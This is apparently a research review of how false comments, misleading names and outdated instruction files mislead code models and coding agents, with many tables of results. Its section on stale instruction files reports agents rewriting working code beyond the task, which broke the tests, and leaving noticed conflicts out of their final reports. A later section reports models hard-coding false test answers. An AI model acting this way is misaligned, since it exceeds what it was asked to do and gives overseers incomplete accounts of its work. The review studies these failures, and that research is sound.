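|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.7% | 2.5% | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.6% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| o4-mini | 99.0% | 13.6% | 1.5% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.6% | 27.6% | 10.8% | 8.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, direct | 85.6% | 7.9% | 7.3% | 3.9% |
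| GPT-4.1, direct | 78.8% | 30.5% | 27.4% | 20.7% |

The first six models in the table used extended reasoning and the last two answered directly. Across all 16 models, generic comments caused an average drop of 16.0%. (This figure is from the paper's own table; its text gives 20.0%.) The average drop was 7.4% for the seven models that reasoned at length and 22.7% for the nine that answered directly.

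The older models did about as badly on the new problems as on the original ones. For example, generic comments lowered GPT-4o's score by 21% on the new problems and by 20% in CodeCrash. So the effect does not depend on the problems that Lam and colleagues chose.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were close to perfect with or without false comments, possibly because they read short programs so well that comments had little influence. Good code reading does not always protect a model from false comments, however. Qwen3-235B solved 97.6% of the problems without them, so it would nearly always have done better to follow the code when a comment contradicted it, yet false comments cut its score by more than a quarter. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model from the same family, lost only 5%. Something other than size and reading ability must explain the difference, and the published results do not show what it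 is.

No scores on CodeCrash or *TREAT* appear to have come out for models released in 2026. Rerunning the same problems would probably reveal little about the strongest of these models, since GPT-5 had already reached the top of the scale. Harder programs would be more informative, particularly ones long enough that even a strong model sometimes misreads them. It is also unknown how current models handle natural false comments in this task, such as outdated docstrings. An outdated docstring may be wrong in a single word, while the generic comments in CodeCrash contradict the code openly and often.

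### Misleading names as a comparison

Function and variable names, like comments, show a reader what code is for, and a programmer can usually change them without affecting what the program does. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) used this to separate the effect of losing a true clue from the harm caused by a false one, which is not possible with CodeCrash.

The researchers prepared several versions of the same code. One kept its original names, another used uninformative placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`, and a third took its names from an unrelated piece of code, so that they consistently suggested a different purpose. The researchers then showed models the code with two descriptions, a correct one and one of the unrelated code, and asked which was right.

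| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

The last three models scored almost as well when the names were removed, so they could choose the right description from the code's structure alone. With misleading names, they chose wrongly about a quarter of the time, even though the structure was unchanged. This is good evidence that they gave the names too much weight, because it rules out the explanation that they could not read the code without helpful names. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did need the names to some extent, fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing.

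Misleading names also lower performance on other tasks. When models had to complete a half-written function, misleading names reduced pass@1 by 17% to 34%. Placeholders reduced it much less, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored slightly higher with them than with the original names.

Shen and colleagues tried to reduce the effect by changing the prompt and by fine-tuning, but the pattern persisted. They note that this does not show that every such attempt must fail. The study appeared in September 2026, but the models are old, and a current model may well do better. The design is still the most useful part of the study for research on comments, because the placeholders serve the same purpose as the no-comments control described earlier.

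### Why the effect depends on the task

False text does not always lower scores. Lam and colleagues also ran the CRUXEval problems in reverse, giving models the output and asking for an input that would produce it. Generic false comments raised scores by 4% on average for direct answers, while false hints lowered them by 20%. The researchers attribute the increase to the fact that many different inputs can lead to the same output. A comment that describes part of a program as irrelevant may steer the model towards a simple input that avoids that part, and such an input is often acceptable. The comments were still influencing the models, so a stable or rising score doesn't prove that a model has learned to discount them.

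*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) found that false comments did not significantly lower the rate at which eight models detected security vulnerabilities, though its 100 code samples were too few to rule out a small effect. Newer models alone do not explain the difference from CodeCrash, because both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and generic comments lowered each one's CodeCrash score by about 15%. The studies also used different comments and tasks, so the comparison is loose.

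Thornton suggests that finding a vulnerability is mostly recognizing a known pattern, which takes less open-ended reasoning than working out what a program does. This is plausible because a model can recognize a dangerous line even if it has misunderstood the lines around it. To predict an output, it usually has to get every relevant step right, so a comment that leads it to skip one step can make the answer wrong.

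Shen and colleagues got broadly similar results. They asked three models for the type of a variable, such as whether it held a number or a list, and selected cases where a few lines of nearby code were enough to determine the answer. Giving the variable a misleading name changed accuracy by less than 3 points in either direction, and none of the changes was statistically significant. However, this test changed only one name per program, while the earlier tests replaced all the local names, so the smaller amount of false information may explain some of the difference in results.

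At the other extreme, a model writing new code may have no existing code to check a comment against. *Talking to Itself While Coding* found that comments from another model improved results only when the comments were correct.

These differences affect how researchers should test a model trained to resist false comments. If all the training and test questions ask for a program's output, the model may improve by learning to trace programs more carefully. That skill would help little in choosing between two descriptions, where the models already understood the code well enough and went wrong only when the names misled them.

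## Effects of comments on writing and repairing code

When a model writes new code, rather than reading finished code as in CodeCrash, a comment often specifies what the code should do, so following it is usually right.

### When the comment is the specification

A false docstring can conflict with the tests, just as it can with a training target. If a model gets only the signature of `find_item` and the false docstring, it should correctly write the forward loop the docstring calls for, but that loop will fail tests taken from the original function. So a fall in pass@1 with false docstrings doesn't by itself show that a model trusts comments too much, because the false docstring may have made the task impossible.

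Faulty docstrings have also made tasks impossible by accident. *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes* (2026) audited ClassEval, a benchmark in which models write whole Python classes from skeletons with docstrings. It found docstrings that left out conditions a correct solution needed, and others that had the wrong names or types.

Researchers sometimes treat the docstring as authoritative even when there is code to read. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tests code repair with instructions to leave the docstring unchanged and use it to understand what the function should do. A model trained to always trust the code over the docstring would do badly on such a test, because the code is known to be faulty.

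Strong models also depend on good specifications. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) used formal specifications, which state the required behavior precisely enough for a program to check the code against them. In nearly every comparison, models produced valid code more often from a carefully prepared specification than from one they had written themselves. Because changing the specification also changes what the code must satisfy, the gap doesn't directly measure errors in the models' own specifications.

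### Comments from stronger models

A model often has both a description of the task and a comment proposing how to do it. It can then check the comment against the description, but not against finished code. *Talking to Itself While Coding* tested this situation with programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

Three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each solved the problems and began every solution with 5 to 15 lines of comments explaining the algorithm. The researchers discarded the code and put the comments at the start of a weaker model's answer. The weaker model saw the full problem and continued from the comments as if it had written them. The researchers paired each stronger model with each of four weaker models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, making 12 pairs.

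| Text at the start of the answer | Average change in pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Comments from a solution that passed | +17.2 points |
| The same comments with their lines shuffled | +11.7 points |
| Comments from a solution that failed | About 0 |
| Random text of the same length | −17.9 points |
| Comments for a different problem | −20.8 points |

The paper gives these changes as percentages, but they are percentage points. Comments from passing solutions raised the average score from 44.8% to 61.9%, a relative gain of 38%. Comments for a different problem lowered it from 44.8% to 23.9%, a relative loss of 46%.

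In one easy problem, a typist may have held down one key for too long, and the program has to count the strings the typist could have meant. Without a comment, Qwen3-8B multiplied the lengths of the runs of repeated letters. It solved the problem when given Gemini's comment, which explained that the answer was a sum.

The result for failed solutions is weak evidence about false comments. These comments came from problems the stronger models couldn't solve, and the weaker models solved at most 11% of those problems without help. Their scores had little room to fall, and a correct comment might not have helped much either. The researchers acknowledge this and base their conclusions on other comparisons.

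Comments for a different problem did slightly more harm than random text, even though their topic should make them the easiest to dismiss. Across 10,076 paired attempts, the models solved 946 problems only with the random text and 650 only with the comments for a different problem. So the models did follow the content of those comments to some extent, but most of the harm came from having any useless text at the start of their answers. The position may matter a good deal. Models might handle the same text better in a prompt, where somebody else's comments are less unusual.

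The effect also appeared outside short Python puzzles. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with comments from Claude Opus 4.7, on tasks that required a whole Java or C# class to fit into an existing project. In Java, correct comments turned 41 failures into passes and 16 passes into failures, while comments for a different task turned 18 failures into passes and 65 passes into failures.

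A model that ignored good comments couldn't easily replace them with its own. The researchers tried nine ways of asking the weaker models for more, fewer or different comments. Only one produced a significant gain in any of the four models, raising Qwen3-8B's score by 4.4 points. This was about a quarter of the 18.1 points the model gained on average from correct outside comments.

### One false step in a correct comment

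The study's smaller experiment with false comments is its most useful part for judging whether models discount misleading comments. The researchers took correct comments from Gemini and had a language model make one central step wrong, such as the choice of algorithm or a key condition. The edits changed an average of 2.3 lines out of about 10 and kept the length and confident tone. The experiment used the same problems that the correct comments had helped with, which avoids the weakness of the comparison with failed solutions.

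| Model | No added comments | Correct comments | One step made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 71.3% | 85.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 70.8% | 48.2% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 43.9% | 58.3% | 41.9% |
| CodeGeeX4-9B | 26.4% | 52.3% | 28.4% |

One false step removed most or all of the gain from comments in every model. Only Qwen3-8B did significantly worse than it had with no comments, but that comparison understates the harm, because seven or eight of the ten lines were still true. The shuffling result shows that the lines help largely independently of one another, so a model that ignored the false step could have kept some of the benefit of the rest.

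Another test helps separate the harm of a false step from the loss of a true one. The researchers made correct comments vague but not false by replacing specific algorithms and conditions with general descriptions. Compared with the original comments, the vague ones lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 7.0 points and Seed-Coder-8B's by 5.3, while making one step false lowered them by 22.6 and 16.4 points. The two tests used slightly different sets of problems, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the models were following the false step, and had not merely lost useful information.

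Adding hedges such as "maybe" and "I think" to correct comments made no significant difference to the score of either model tested. If the same is true of false comments, hedging them would do little to stop them from misleading a model.

None of these models had any special training to resist false comments, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would help. It would be a good test of a trained model, though. If the model had learned to discount only false comments, it would lose little when a single step became false and still gain from the correct comments. Current frontier models might already do better than these small ones, but the study used them only to write comments and didn't test how they respond to false ones.

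Some weaker evidence comes from older models. In *The Impact of Adversarial In-Context Examples on Code Generation Models*, Mazurava (2026) added short misleading comments to prompts and found that CodeGen, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder wrote correct code less often. The effect was less consistent for whole classes than for single functions.

### Comments in bug repair

A model repairing a bug can compare the comment with existing code, but that code is wrong. Vitale and colleagues describe an Android method that empties a queue. According to its comment, the method also notifies nearby devices of the change, but the line that should do this is missing. The bug is apparent only from the comment, as in the earlier sorting example.

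The study trained and tested the models with and without comments, in all four combinations. CodeT5+ (220 million parameters) and DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) were each trained on 93,098 pairs of faulty and repaired methods and tested on another 11,637. The scoring does not count correct repairs that differ from the developers' own.

CodeT5+ repaired 9.80% of the bugs when both the training and test data had comments, three times as many as when neither did. DeepSeek-Coder repaired 12.77%, 2.3 times as many as it did without comments in either. When only the training data had comments, each model's repair rate was about half a percentage point lower than with no comments at all. The researchers consider this negligible, although it is a relative loss of 15% for CodeT5+ and 9% for DeepSeek-Coder.

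The comments were meant to be accurate. GPT-3.5 wrote five sentences about each repaired method, covering what it does, why it exists, how it works, how to use it and what properties it has. Two of the researchers checked the comments in a sample of 400 and rated how well they described the code, with a median score of 4 out of 5. The study therefore measures what a model would lose by learning to discount all comments. The two models trained with comments would lose 7.0 and 7.7 points, well over half of their scores.

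Real comments would probably help less. The sentences about how a method works are the most likely to reveal the repair, and when the researchers removed them from both training and testing, CodeT5+ scored about 6.2%. That is nearly twice its score with no comments, but far below 9.80%.

An accurate comment can also cause a model to repair code incorrectly. One method saved a user's answer and then published the result in an event. The correct repair was to stop recording the answer's ID in the event, but the model recorded the whole answer there instead. The comment mentioned catching "any exceptions to set in the event", which may have led the model to keep setting something. When the researchers deleted that phrase, the model made the correct repair.

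Larger models can benefit without fine-tuning. GPT-4.1's score rose from 6.11% to 8.63% when the researchers added the comments.

### Comments that describe a bug

A comment written from faulty code can describe the code correctly and still be wrong about what the code should do. Someone documenting the Android method as it stood would mention emptying the queue and leave out the notification. Because that comment matches the code, a check for conflicts between the two would miss the error.

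Vitale and colleagues tested their models with comments that described the faulty code. CodeT5+'s score fell from 3.26% to 2.92% if it had trained without comments, and from 2.78% to 2.67% if it had trained with them. The model trained with comments had gained 7.0 points from accurate comments and lost only 0.1 from these, but this is weak evidence of selective discounting. Its score was already too low to fall far, and a comment that repeats what the code does gives the model little new information to follow or reject.

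Describing a bug as intended behavior appears to do more harm when a model writes tests. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models wrote docstrings for faulty methods and then used the docstrings to write tests. Two people checked whether each docstring preserved the bug or described the correct behavior.

| Model | Test suites misled when the docstring preserved the bug | Test suites misled when it described the correct behavior |
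|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 of 48 (50%) | 13 of 198 (7%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 23 of 66 (35%) | 11 of 151 (7%) |

The comparison doesn't prove that the docstrings caused the bad tests, because a subtle bug might both get into the docstring and directly mislead the model when it writes the tests. Still, one would expect this pattern if the model treats the docstring as the specification.

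An early study, *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023), was more optimistic about comments of this kind. The researchers had models continue Java code from just before where a programmer had once made a one-statement mistake, then counted how often the models reproduced the mistake or wrote the later correction. The larger version of Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, produced 1.96 mistakes for every correction without a comment and 1.56 with a comment generated from the faulty line. The same kind of comment made the ratio 13% to 19% worse for the other models, PolyCoder and CodeGen.

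With misleading comments, Codex reproduced 36% more of the known mistakes than with no comments, but it also made 71% more corrections, so the ratio of mistakes to corrections fell. The researchers concluded from this ratio that even misleading comments helped Codex. Comments generated from the corrected line lowered the ratio to 1.03, so Codex was sensitive to what the comments described. These models are long out of date, and the result is mainly of historical interest.

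### Switching comments on and off inside a model

The experiments described so far changed the text a model received. Imani and colleagues instead shifted the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers each layer computes as it processes text.

They first took Java files from popular Apache projects and made a second copy of each without its comments. They ran both copies through a model and recorded the activations at the last token, which can carry information from the whole file. At each layer, they then trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of file apart. If e is the list of activations, the classifier estimates the probability that the file has comments as

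P(comments) = sigmoid(w · e + b)

Here w and b are numbers learned from the examples, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The list w also gives a direction. Moving the activations along it makes the classifier more confident that comments are present, and moving them the other way makes it less confident. With v as a step of length 1 in that direction, the researchers replaced e with

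e′ = e + εv

They chose the smallest ε that raised the probability to 99% to switch the concept on, or lowered it to 1% to switch it off. They did this only in layers where the classifier met an 84% accuracy threshold. The input text stayed the same, so a model could have comments in its input while its activations resembled those for code without comments.

All three models came from the Qwen2.5 family and had 32 billion parameters. One specialized in code, one was for general use and one was a reasoning model. The tasks were translating Java programs into other languages, completing unfinished code and revising code in response to a reviewer's remarks. The table gives the scores before and after the change for the concept of comments in general.

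| Task and measure | Concept switched | Code model | General model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation to Python, % correct | Off | 51.2 → 53.5 | 39.5 → 48.8 | 76.7 → 86.0 |
| Translation to Python, % correct | On | 46.5 → 60.5 | 41.9 → 51.2 | 83.7 → 69.8 |
| Completion, % exact match | Off | 13.9 → 13.2 | 18.1 → 18.1 | 13.9 → 13.2 |
| Completion, % exact match | On | 12.8 → 10.3 | 16.0 → 17.1 | 11.4 → 11.7 |
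| Revision, similarity to the correct code | Off | 81.0 → 81.9 | 86.7 → 81.1 | 77.8 → 77.9 |
| Revision, similarity to the correct code | On | 62.9 → 81.9 | 64.7 → 82.3 | 61.1 → 55.2 |

The researchers switched the concept off for code with comments and on for code without them, so the starting scores differ. Switching it off improved translation in all three models and slightly hurt completion in two. Switching it on had mixed effects in every task.

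The study's headline range of −90% to +67% makes the effects look larger than they were. Both figures are relative changes from tests of particular types of comment. The +67% is a rise from three correct translations to five on 12 programs (25.0% to 41.7%). The −90% is a fall in the similarity between the reasoning model's whole output and the correct code. After the researchers trimmed irrelevant text from the output, the similarity rose from 72.4 to 82.2. So the model probably added more text around its code, and the code itself was no worse. In the revision task, the share of exact matches didn't change in any condition.

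It is also unclear how much the changes had to do with comments. For the code model and the general model, translation improved whether the researchers switched the concept on or off. The test had only 43 programs, so each one was worth 2.3 points, and some of the differences may be due to chance. Shifting the activations in any direction could also have effects of its own. A control with shifts of the same size in random directions would have tested this, but the researchers considered it unnecessary because earlier work had shown that guided shifts could steer models.

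The classifiers learned only whether a file has comments, not whether the comments are true, so switching the concept off is closer to making a model ignore all comments than to making it discount the false ones.

Researchers could look for a representation of falsehood by training a classifier on the model's activations for pairs of identical functions, one with a true docstring and one with a false one. If the classifier also worked on new kinds of error, they could shift the activations towards "false" and see whether the model relied less on the comment. Running the same test before and after fine-tuning on misleading comments could help show whether the model had learned to recognize false comments or only to pay less attention to all comments.

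## Coding agents given outdated documentation

A coding agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to read files, edit them and run commands. It can often check documentation by reading the code or running it.

Much of the documentation that agents receive is in instruction files, which developers write specifically for them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a file named `CLAUDE.md`, and OpenAI's Codex CLI reads `AGENTS.md`. Such a file might include these lines:

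```markdown
- Use print() for progress messages.
- Run the tests with: pytest tests/ifds
- Do not import requests. We are replacing it with httpx.
```

The first two lines become outdated if the team switches from `print` to Python's `logging` module, or moves its tests, without updating the file. The line about `requests` conflicts with the code from the day someone writes it, because the team hasn't finished the replacement.

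### How instruction files go out of date

Claude Code loads `CLAUDE.md` at the start of every session, so an outdated line reaches the model in every task until someone corrects it. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* advises users to review their files periodically and remove outdated instructions.

Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, studied 557 real sessions and found 3,033 occasions when an agent searched, read or wrote documentation. Instruction files accounted for 35.4% of these, not counting when they were loaded automatically at the start of a session. Gao and Chen saw no case in which an agent explicitly used documentation to check code.

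Most lines in instruction files that name a file or folder are correct. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 such claims in 3,346 open-source projects and estimated that 2.2% were real errors. With about 12 claims per project, roughly a quarter of projects would have at least one error if the errors fell at random. When a code change made a claim false, developers corrected the claim 61% of the time, usually in the same commit (a saved set of changes).

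Rules about which parts of a program may import which others were less accurate. The code already broke 33 of 184 such rules (18%) on the day developers wrote them, and nearly all of those 33 stayed broken. Ghimire and Damian conclude that such rules often describe the architecture a team wants rather than the one it has.

*Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) ran an automatic checker on the instruction files of 356 projects and found outdated references to code in 23.0% of the projects. *Codified Context* (2026), a report on one complex project, provides a little evidence of harm in ordinary work. Outdated documents led agents at least twice to write code that conflicted with recent changes.

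### A written standard against the code

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues reported the first controlled test of a conflict between documentation and code in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (August 2026). They gave agents a file named `STYLE.md` with ten coding rules, in a project whose existing code broke either four or all ten of them. The agents then wrote a series of new functions, and a script checked whether each one followed the rules or the existing code.

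In all 39 trials, the agents followed the standard whenever it conflicted with the code. At first, the standard described good practice and the code broke it, so the agents might have been choosing good practice regardless of the standard. The researchers then swapped them, so that the code followed good practice and the standard didn't. The agents still followed the standard, even when that meant storing money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors.

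A further experiment measured the effect of a wrong standard. Agents wrote the better form in 100% of decisions when the standard agreed with the code, 33% when there was no standard and only the existing code showed the better form, and 0% when the standard required the worse form. In this test, an outdated standard was therefore worse than none, but these agents also often failed to copy the existing code when no document contradicted it.

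Mohammadi and colleagues did not determine why the agents followed the standard rather than the code. The agents might have treated the standard as more authoritative, generally favored written rules over code, or been influenced by the order in which they read the two.

### Forty projects with an outdated file

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (October 2026), Xu and Wu studied that question by building 40 small Python projects in which the code consistently followed one set of conventions and the instruction file prescribed another. Each project came with a feature request that required four or five choices between the two sets. The choices covered 16 kinds of convention, such as whether to use `print` or `logging`. For each kind, the file prescribed one option in some projects and the other option in others, so a model's own preference for `logging`, say,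 would favor neither the file nor the code overall.

The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each worked on every project twice under two conditions, for 320 runs in all. In one condition, the researchers added a sentence to the user's own instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. The sentence told the agent to follow the existing code's conventions wherever they conflicted with the documentation, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply.

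| Agent | Added sentence | Choices matching the code | Runs that named a conflict | Runs that rewrote existing code | Runs that passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | 7.5% | 79 of 80 | 0 | 80 of 80 |
| Claude Code | Yes | 94.4% | 80 of 80 | 0 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex CLI | No | 0.8% | 2 of 80 | 20 | 63 of 80 |
| Codex CLI | Yes | 88.3% | 80 of 80 | 0 | 80 of 80 |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of the choices matched the outdated file, 4.2% matched the code, and the rest matched neither. With the sentence, 91.4% matched the code, a far larger effect than telling models to ignore comments had in *CodeCrash*.

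Both agents followed the file more often than the code in 14 of the 16 kinds of choice. The exceptions were how to store money and how to handle configuration, where Claude Code followed the file less than half the time. A model that always stored money the same way would match the file about half the time, so Claude Code's defaults may have influenced this choice more than either the file or the code did.

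Codex CLI's rewrites did the clearest harm. In 20 of its 80 runs without the sentence, it changed working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. When the researchers restored the project's original tests, the code from 17 of those 20 runs failed them. In one run, the agent had replaced a named set of constants with plain strings, so the original tests could no longer import the set.

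### Noticing a conflict and resolving it

Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs without the sentence, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs still matched the file. One reply treated the existing code as wrong, listing modules that used `logging` and other conventions "which go against CLAUDE.md".

To discount documentation, a model has to notice that the documentation and the code disagree, and then decide in favor of the code. Claude Code usually noticed the disagreement but did not decide in favor of the code. Training a model only to detect inconsistent documentation might not change that, because the training would not reward it for choosing the code.

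Codex CLI mentioned a conflict in its final reply in only two runs, but in 20 it rewrote existing code to match the file, which it could hardly have done without noticing that the two differed. An agent's final reply can therefore leave out a conflict the agent noticed. Claude Code's replies also don't show whether it noticed the conflict before or after it wrote the new code.

The added sentence contained two instructions, to follow the code and to report inconsistencies. Since Claude Code already reported nearly every conflict, its improvement probably came from the instruction to follow the code. For Codex CLI, the instruction to report inconsistencies may have helped too. Testing the instructions separately would show how much each contributed.

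### Does the ranking of instructions explain it?

Xu and Wu attribute the behavior to how models rank the different parts of their input. Their explanation has three steps:

1. Developers write conventions as commands. "Use `print()` for progress messages" may record how the code worked when someone wrote it, but it remains a command after the code changes.
2. Agent software delivers the instruction file as an instruction. Claude Code puts it in a user message, with a preamble that tells the model "you MUST follow them exactly as written". The model sees the code only when it opens a file, as the output of a tool.
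3. Developers train models to rank system and user messages above tool output. This protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of an agent.

On this account, an outdated line outranks the current code because the line still counts as an instruction and the code counts as tool output. Xu and Wu correctly predicted that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that an instruction to put the code first would reverse the outcome. The file and its position were the same in both conditions, so the agents were clearly able to find and apply the code's conventions, but chose not to without that instruction.

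But the experiment always presented the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Perhaps models prefer an explicit rule to a pattern they have to infer from examples, wherever each one appears. That would produce the same two results, because the added sentence is also an explicit rule.

Mohammadi and colleagues' results are some evidence for this alternative. Agent software doesn't normally load a file called `STYLE.md`, so the agents probably opened it with a tool, as they did the code. They still followed the standard over the code every time. However, the tasks told the agents to reread the standard, which may have led them to rank it higher than its place in the input would suggest.

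The agents' system prompts, which their makers write and which outrank all other instructions, complicate the explanation further. Claude Code's system prompt includes the instruction to "write code that reads like the surrounding code", according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) recorded what successive versions of Claude Code send to the model, and found part of this instruction from version 2.1.154 onwards. If version 2.1.302, which Xu and Wu tested, still included it, then Claude Code usually followed the file even though a higher-ranked instruction favored the code. This could be because the preamble to the file states that the file overrides the model's default behavior.

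Xu and Wu argue that this preamble isn't necessary, because Codex CLI has no such text and followed the file even more often. But an earlier Codex system prompt, which survives in a copy of the source code under the title *prompt to read AGENTS.md files*, included an instruction that the model "must obey" those files. If the tested version had a similar line, that instruction may be enough to explain why Codex CLI followed the file, even if the model doesn't generally rank instructions above tool output.

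A better test would swap the two sources, putting the existing code in the user's message and the outdated rule in a file the agent opens. If ranking is the main cause, the agent should then follow the code much more often.

### When the file should win

Xu and Wu treat the instruction file as outdated in every project. But a developer new to a project could reasonably have taken the file for a new policy that the code didn't follow yet. So the 90.1% measures how often agents follow the file over the code, but not all of those choices were clearly mistakes. Rewriting working code for a feature request that didn't mention conventions is harder to defend.

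Ghimire and Damian's results suggest that this other kind of conflict is common. When developers write a rule that their code already breaks, they often intend to change the code. An agent that followed Xu and Wu's sentence would keep importing `requests`, as the existing modules do, despite the line about replacing it.

The experiment therefore shows that agents can discount an instruction file when told to, but it doesn't test whether they discount it only when it is wrong. That test would require projects in which the file is right and the code is out of date, along with some evidence of which one to trust, such as the project's history or a stated reason for the rule.

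Xu and Wu suggest that developers train models to distinguish rules from descriptions. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule to follow, while "We use `print` for progress messages" is a description that the model can check against the code. They didn't train a model to do this. A model couldn't rely on wording alone to distinguish rules from descriptions, because many descriptions are worded as commands.

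### Outdated paths and commands

An agent that follows an outdated convention usually gets no error message. An outdated file path is different, because the agent finds nothing there. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three real cases of this in November 2026:

- The command for running some of the tests of pyflow, a program for analyzing Python code, named a folder that no longer existed.
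- In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, the instruction file gave the old location of a piece of code.
- The steps for adding a component to aghub, a Rust project, led to a folder that had moved.

The researchers put small bugs into the three projects and asked Claude Code, running either Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5, to fix them. Each of the 22 tasks had three versions, with the outdated line left in place, corrected or removed. The table shows how many of the 732 runs used the old path.

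| Line | Left outdated | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents used an outdated line when their task led them to it. Every task in pyflow ended with running the tests, but no task in cog needed the file whose documented location was wrong. Correct information in the task did not always prevent this. In aghub, Sonnet searched the old folder in 12 of 20 runs even though the bug report named the correct module. Agents sometimes guessed the old folder from the structure of the code, even with the outdated line removed.

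The outdated lines had almost no effect on success. Agents fixed the bug in 242 of 244 runs with the outdated line, 240 with the corrected one and 242 with none. Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 130 later found the right place, usually within a few steps.

Outdated documentation led to extra work, but the researchers could measure this only for Sonnet on the test command. Sonnet averaged 7.8 tool calls per task with the outdated command, the same as with no command, and 5.8 with the correct one. The difference between the outdated and correct commands was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show any difference.

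This design comes closer to testing selective discounting than Xu and Wu's, because it measures what agents gain from a true line as well as what they lose from a false one. The agents relied on the line in both cases and discovered it was false only by trying it. Trying it works when a false line produces a clear error, but even a missing folder didn't always produce one. The test program found no tests and reported an error, but the agents had passed its output through a second command to shorten it, and the system reported that second command's success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the bug fix ran no tests.

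Agents mentioned the problem in the final reply in only 21 of the 133 runs where they used an old path, and none of those replies suggested correcting the instruction file. When the bug report named the faulty function, Sonnet reported the missing test folder in 17 of 20 runs, and usually discovered it was missing while checking its fix. With vaguer reports, it discovered this earlier, while reproducing the bug, and never mentioned it at the end. The tasks didn't ask agents to edit the instruction files, and none did in any of the 732 runs, so the next session would have started with the same outdated line.

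## Fine-tuning on misleading inputs with correct answers

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a code model on false comments paired with correct answers. Shen and colleagues tried fine-tuning to reduce the influence of misleading names, a closely related problem, but that influence persisted. The rest of the evidence comes from training with other kinds of unreliable text: wrong test results, garbled instructions, and irrelevant statements or documents. Wrong test results most resemble misleading comments, because they are false statements about a program's correct behavior and the model has something to check them against.

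### Training with wrong test results

Chen and colleagues trained models to revise programs after failed tests. Some of these tests had swapped expected outputs, but the researchers scored the programs on hidden, correct tests. Each problem had four public tests. The model saw one test that its latest program had failed, with the input, the program's output and the expected output, and could revise its program up to eight times.

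Before training, the researchers recorded a model making up to three attempts at each problem. They cut these records into pieces that each ended just before a new attempt. In training, the model read one piece and wrote only the next program. It did this 16 times per piece, and reinforcement learning made the better programs more likely. Most of the reward depended on how many tests the program passed.

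This method made false feedback easy to add because no model had to generate anything new. The researchers kept the problem and the earlier program, and reran the program on the swapped tests to get a new failure message.

One example shows how false feedback can spoil a program. The problem asked for a function that recognizes prime numbers, but a false test expected it to return `True` for 0. The model added a special case for 0, with a comment saying the feedback required it. The program already treated 2 as not prime, and its comments attributed that to feedback too. The comments repeated false test results and contradicted the problem.

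Strong models made such mistakes too. On 184 problems where two of the four public tests were false, GPT-5's pass@1 fell from 82% on its first attempt to 71% after one round of feedback, and ended at 78%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass@1 fell from 69% to 51% over eight revisions, though it kept improving when all the feedback was true. Both models are from 2025, and Chen and colleagues did not test newer ones.

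Ordinary training, with only true feedback, made two smaller models more prone to changing a program to satisfy a false test they had just seen. The number of such revisions rose from 229 to 855 for Qwen3 8B and from 61 to 196 for R1-Distill 8B. This is unsurprising, because satisfying the test was always right during that training. When the researchers added false feedback to the training data, the counts were 85 for Qwen3 8B and 119 for R1-Distill 8B.

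The false feedback reduced crude errors the most. In Qwen3 8B, it cut the number of revisions that hard-coded the false answer from 435 to 15. Revisions that solved a different problem, one that made the false test look right, fell from 249 to 64 and became the most common kind. These revisions resemble the rationalization that Lam and colleagues saw in *CodeCrash*, where models found reasons to accept a false hint.

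The next table shows the change in pass@1, in percentage points, from a model's first attempt, made without feedback, to its eighth revision. The "familiar" problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

| Model and training feedback | All tests true, familiar problems | All tests true, LiveCodeBench | Two of four tests false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, true only | +10.3 | +7.2 | −5.5 |
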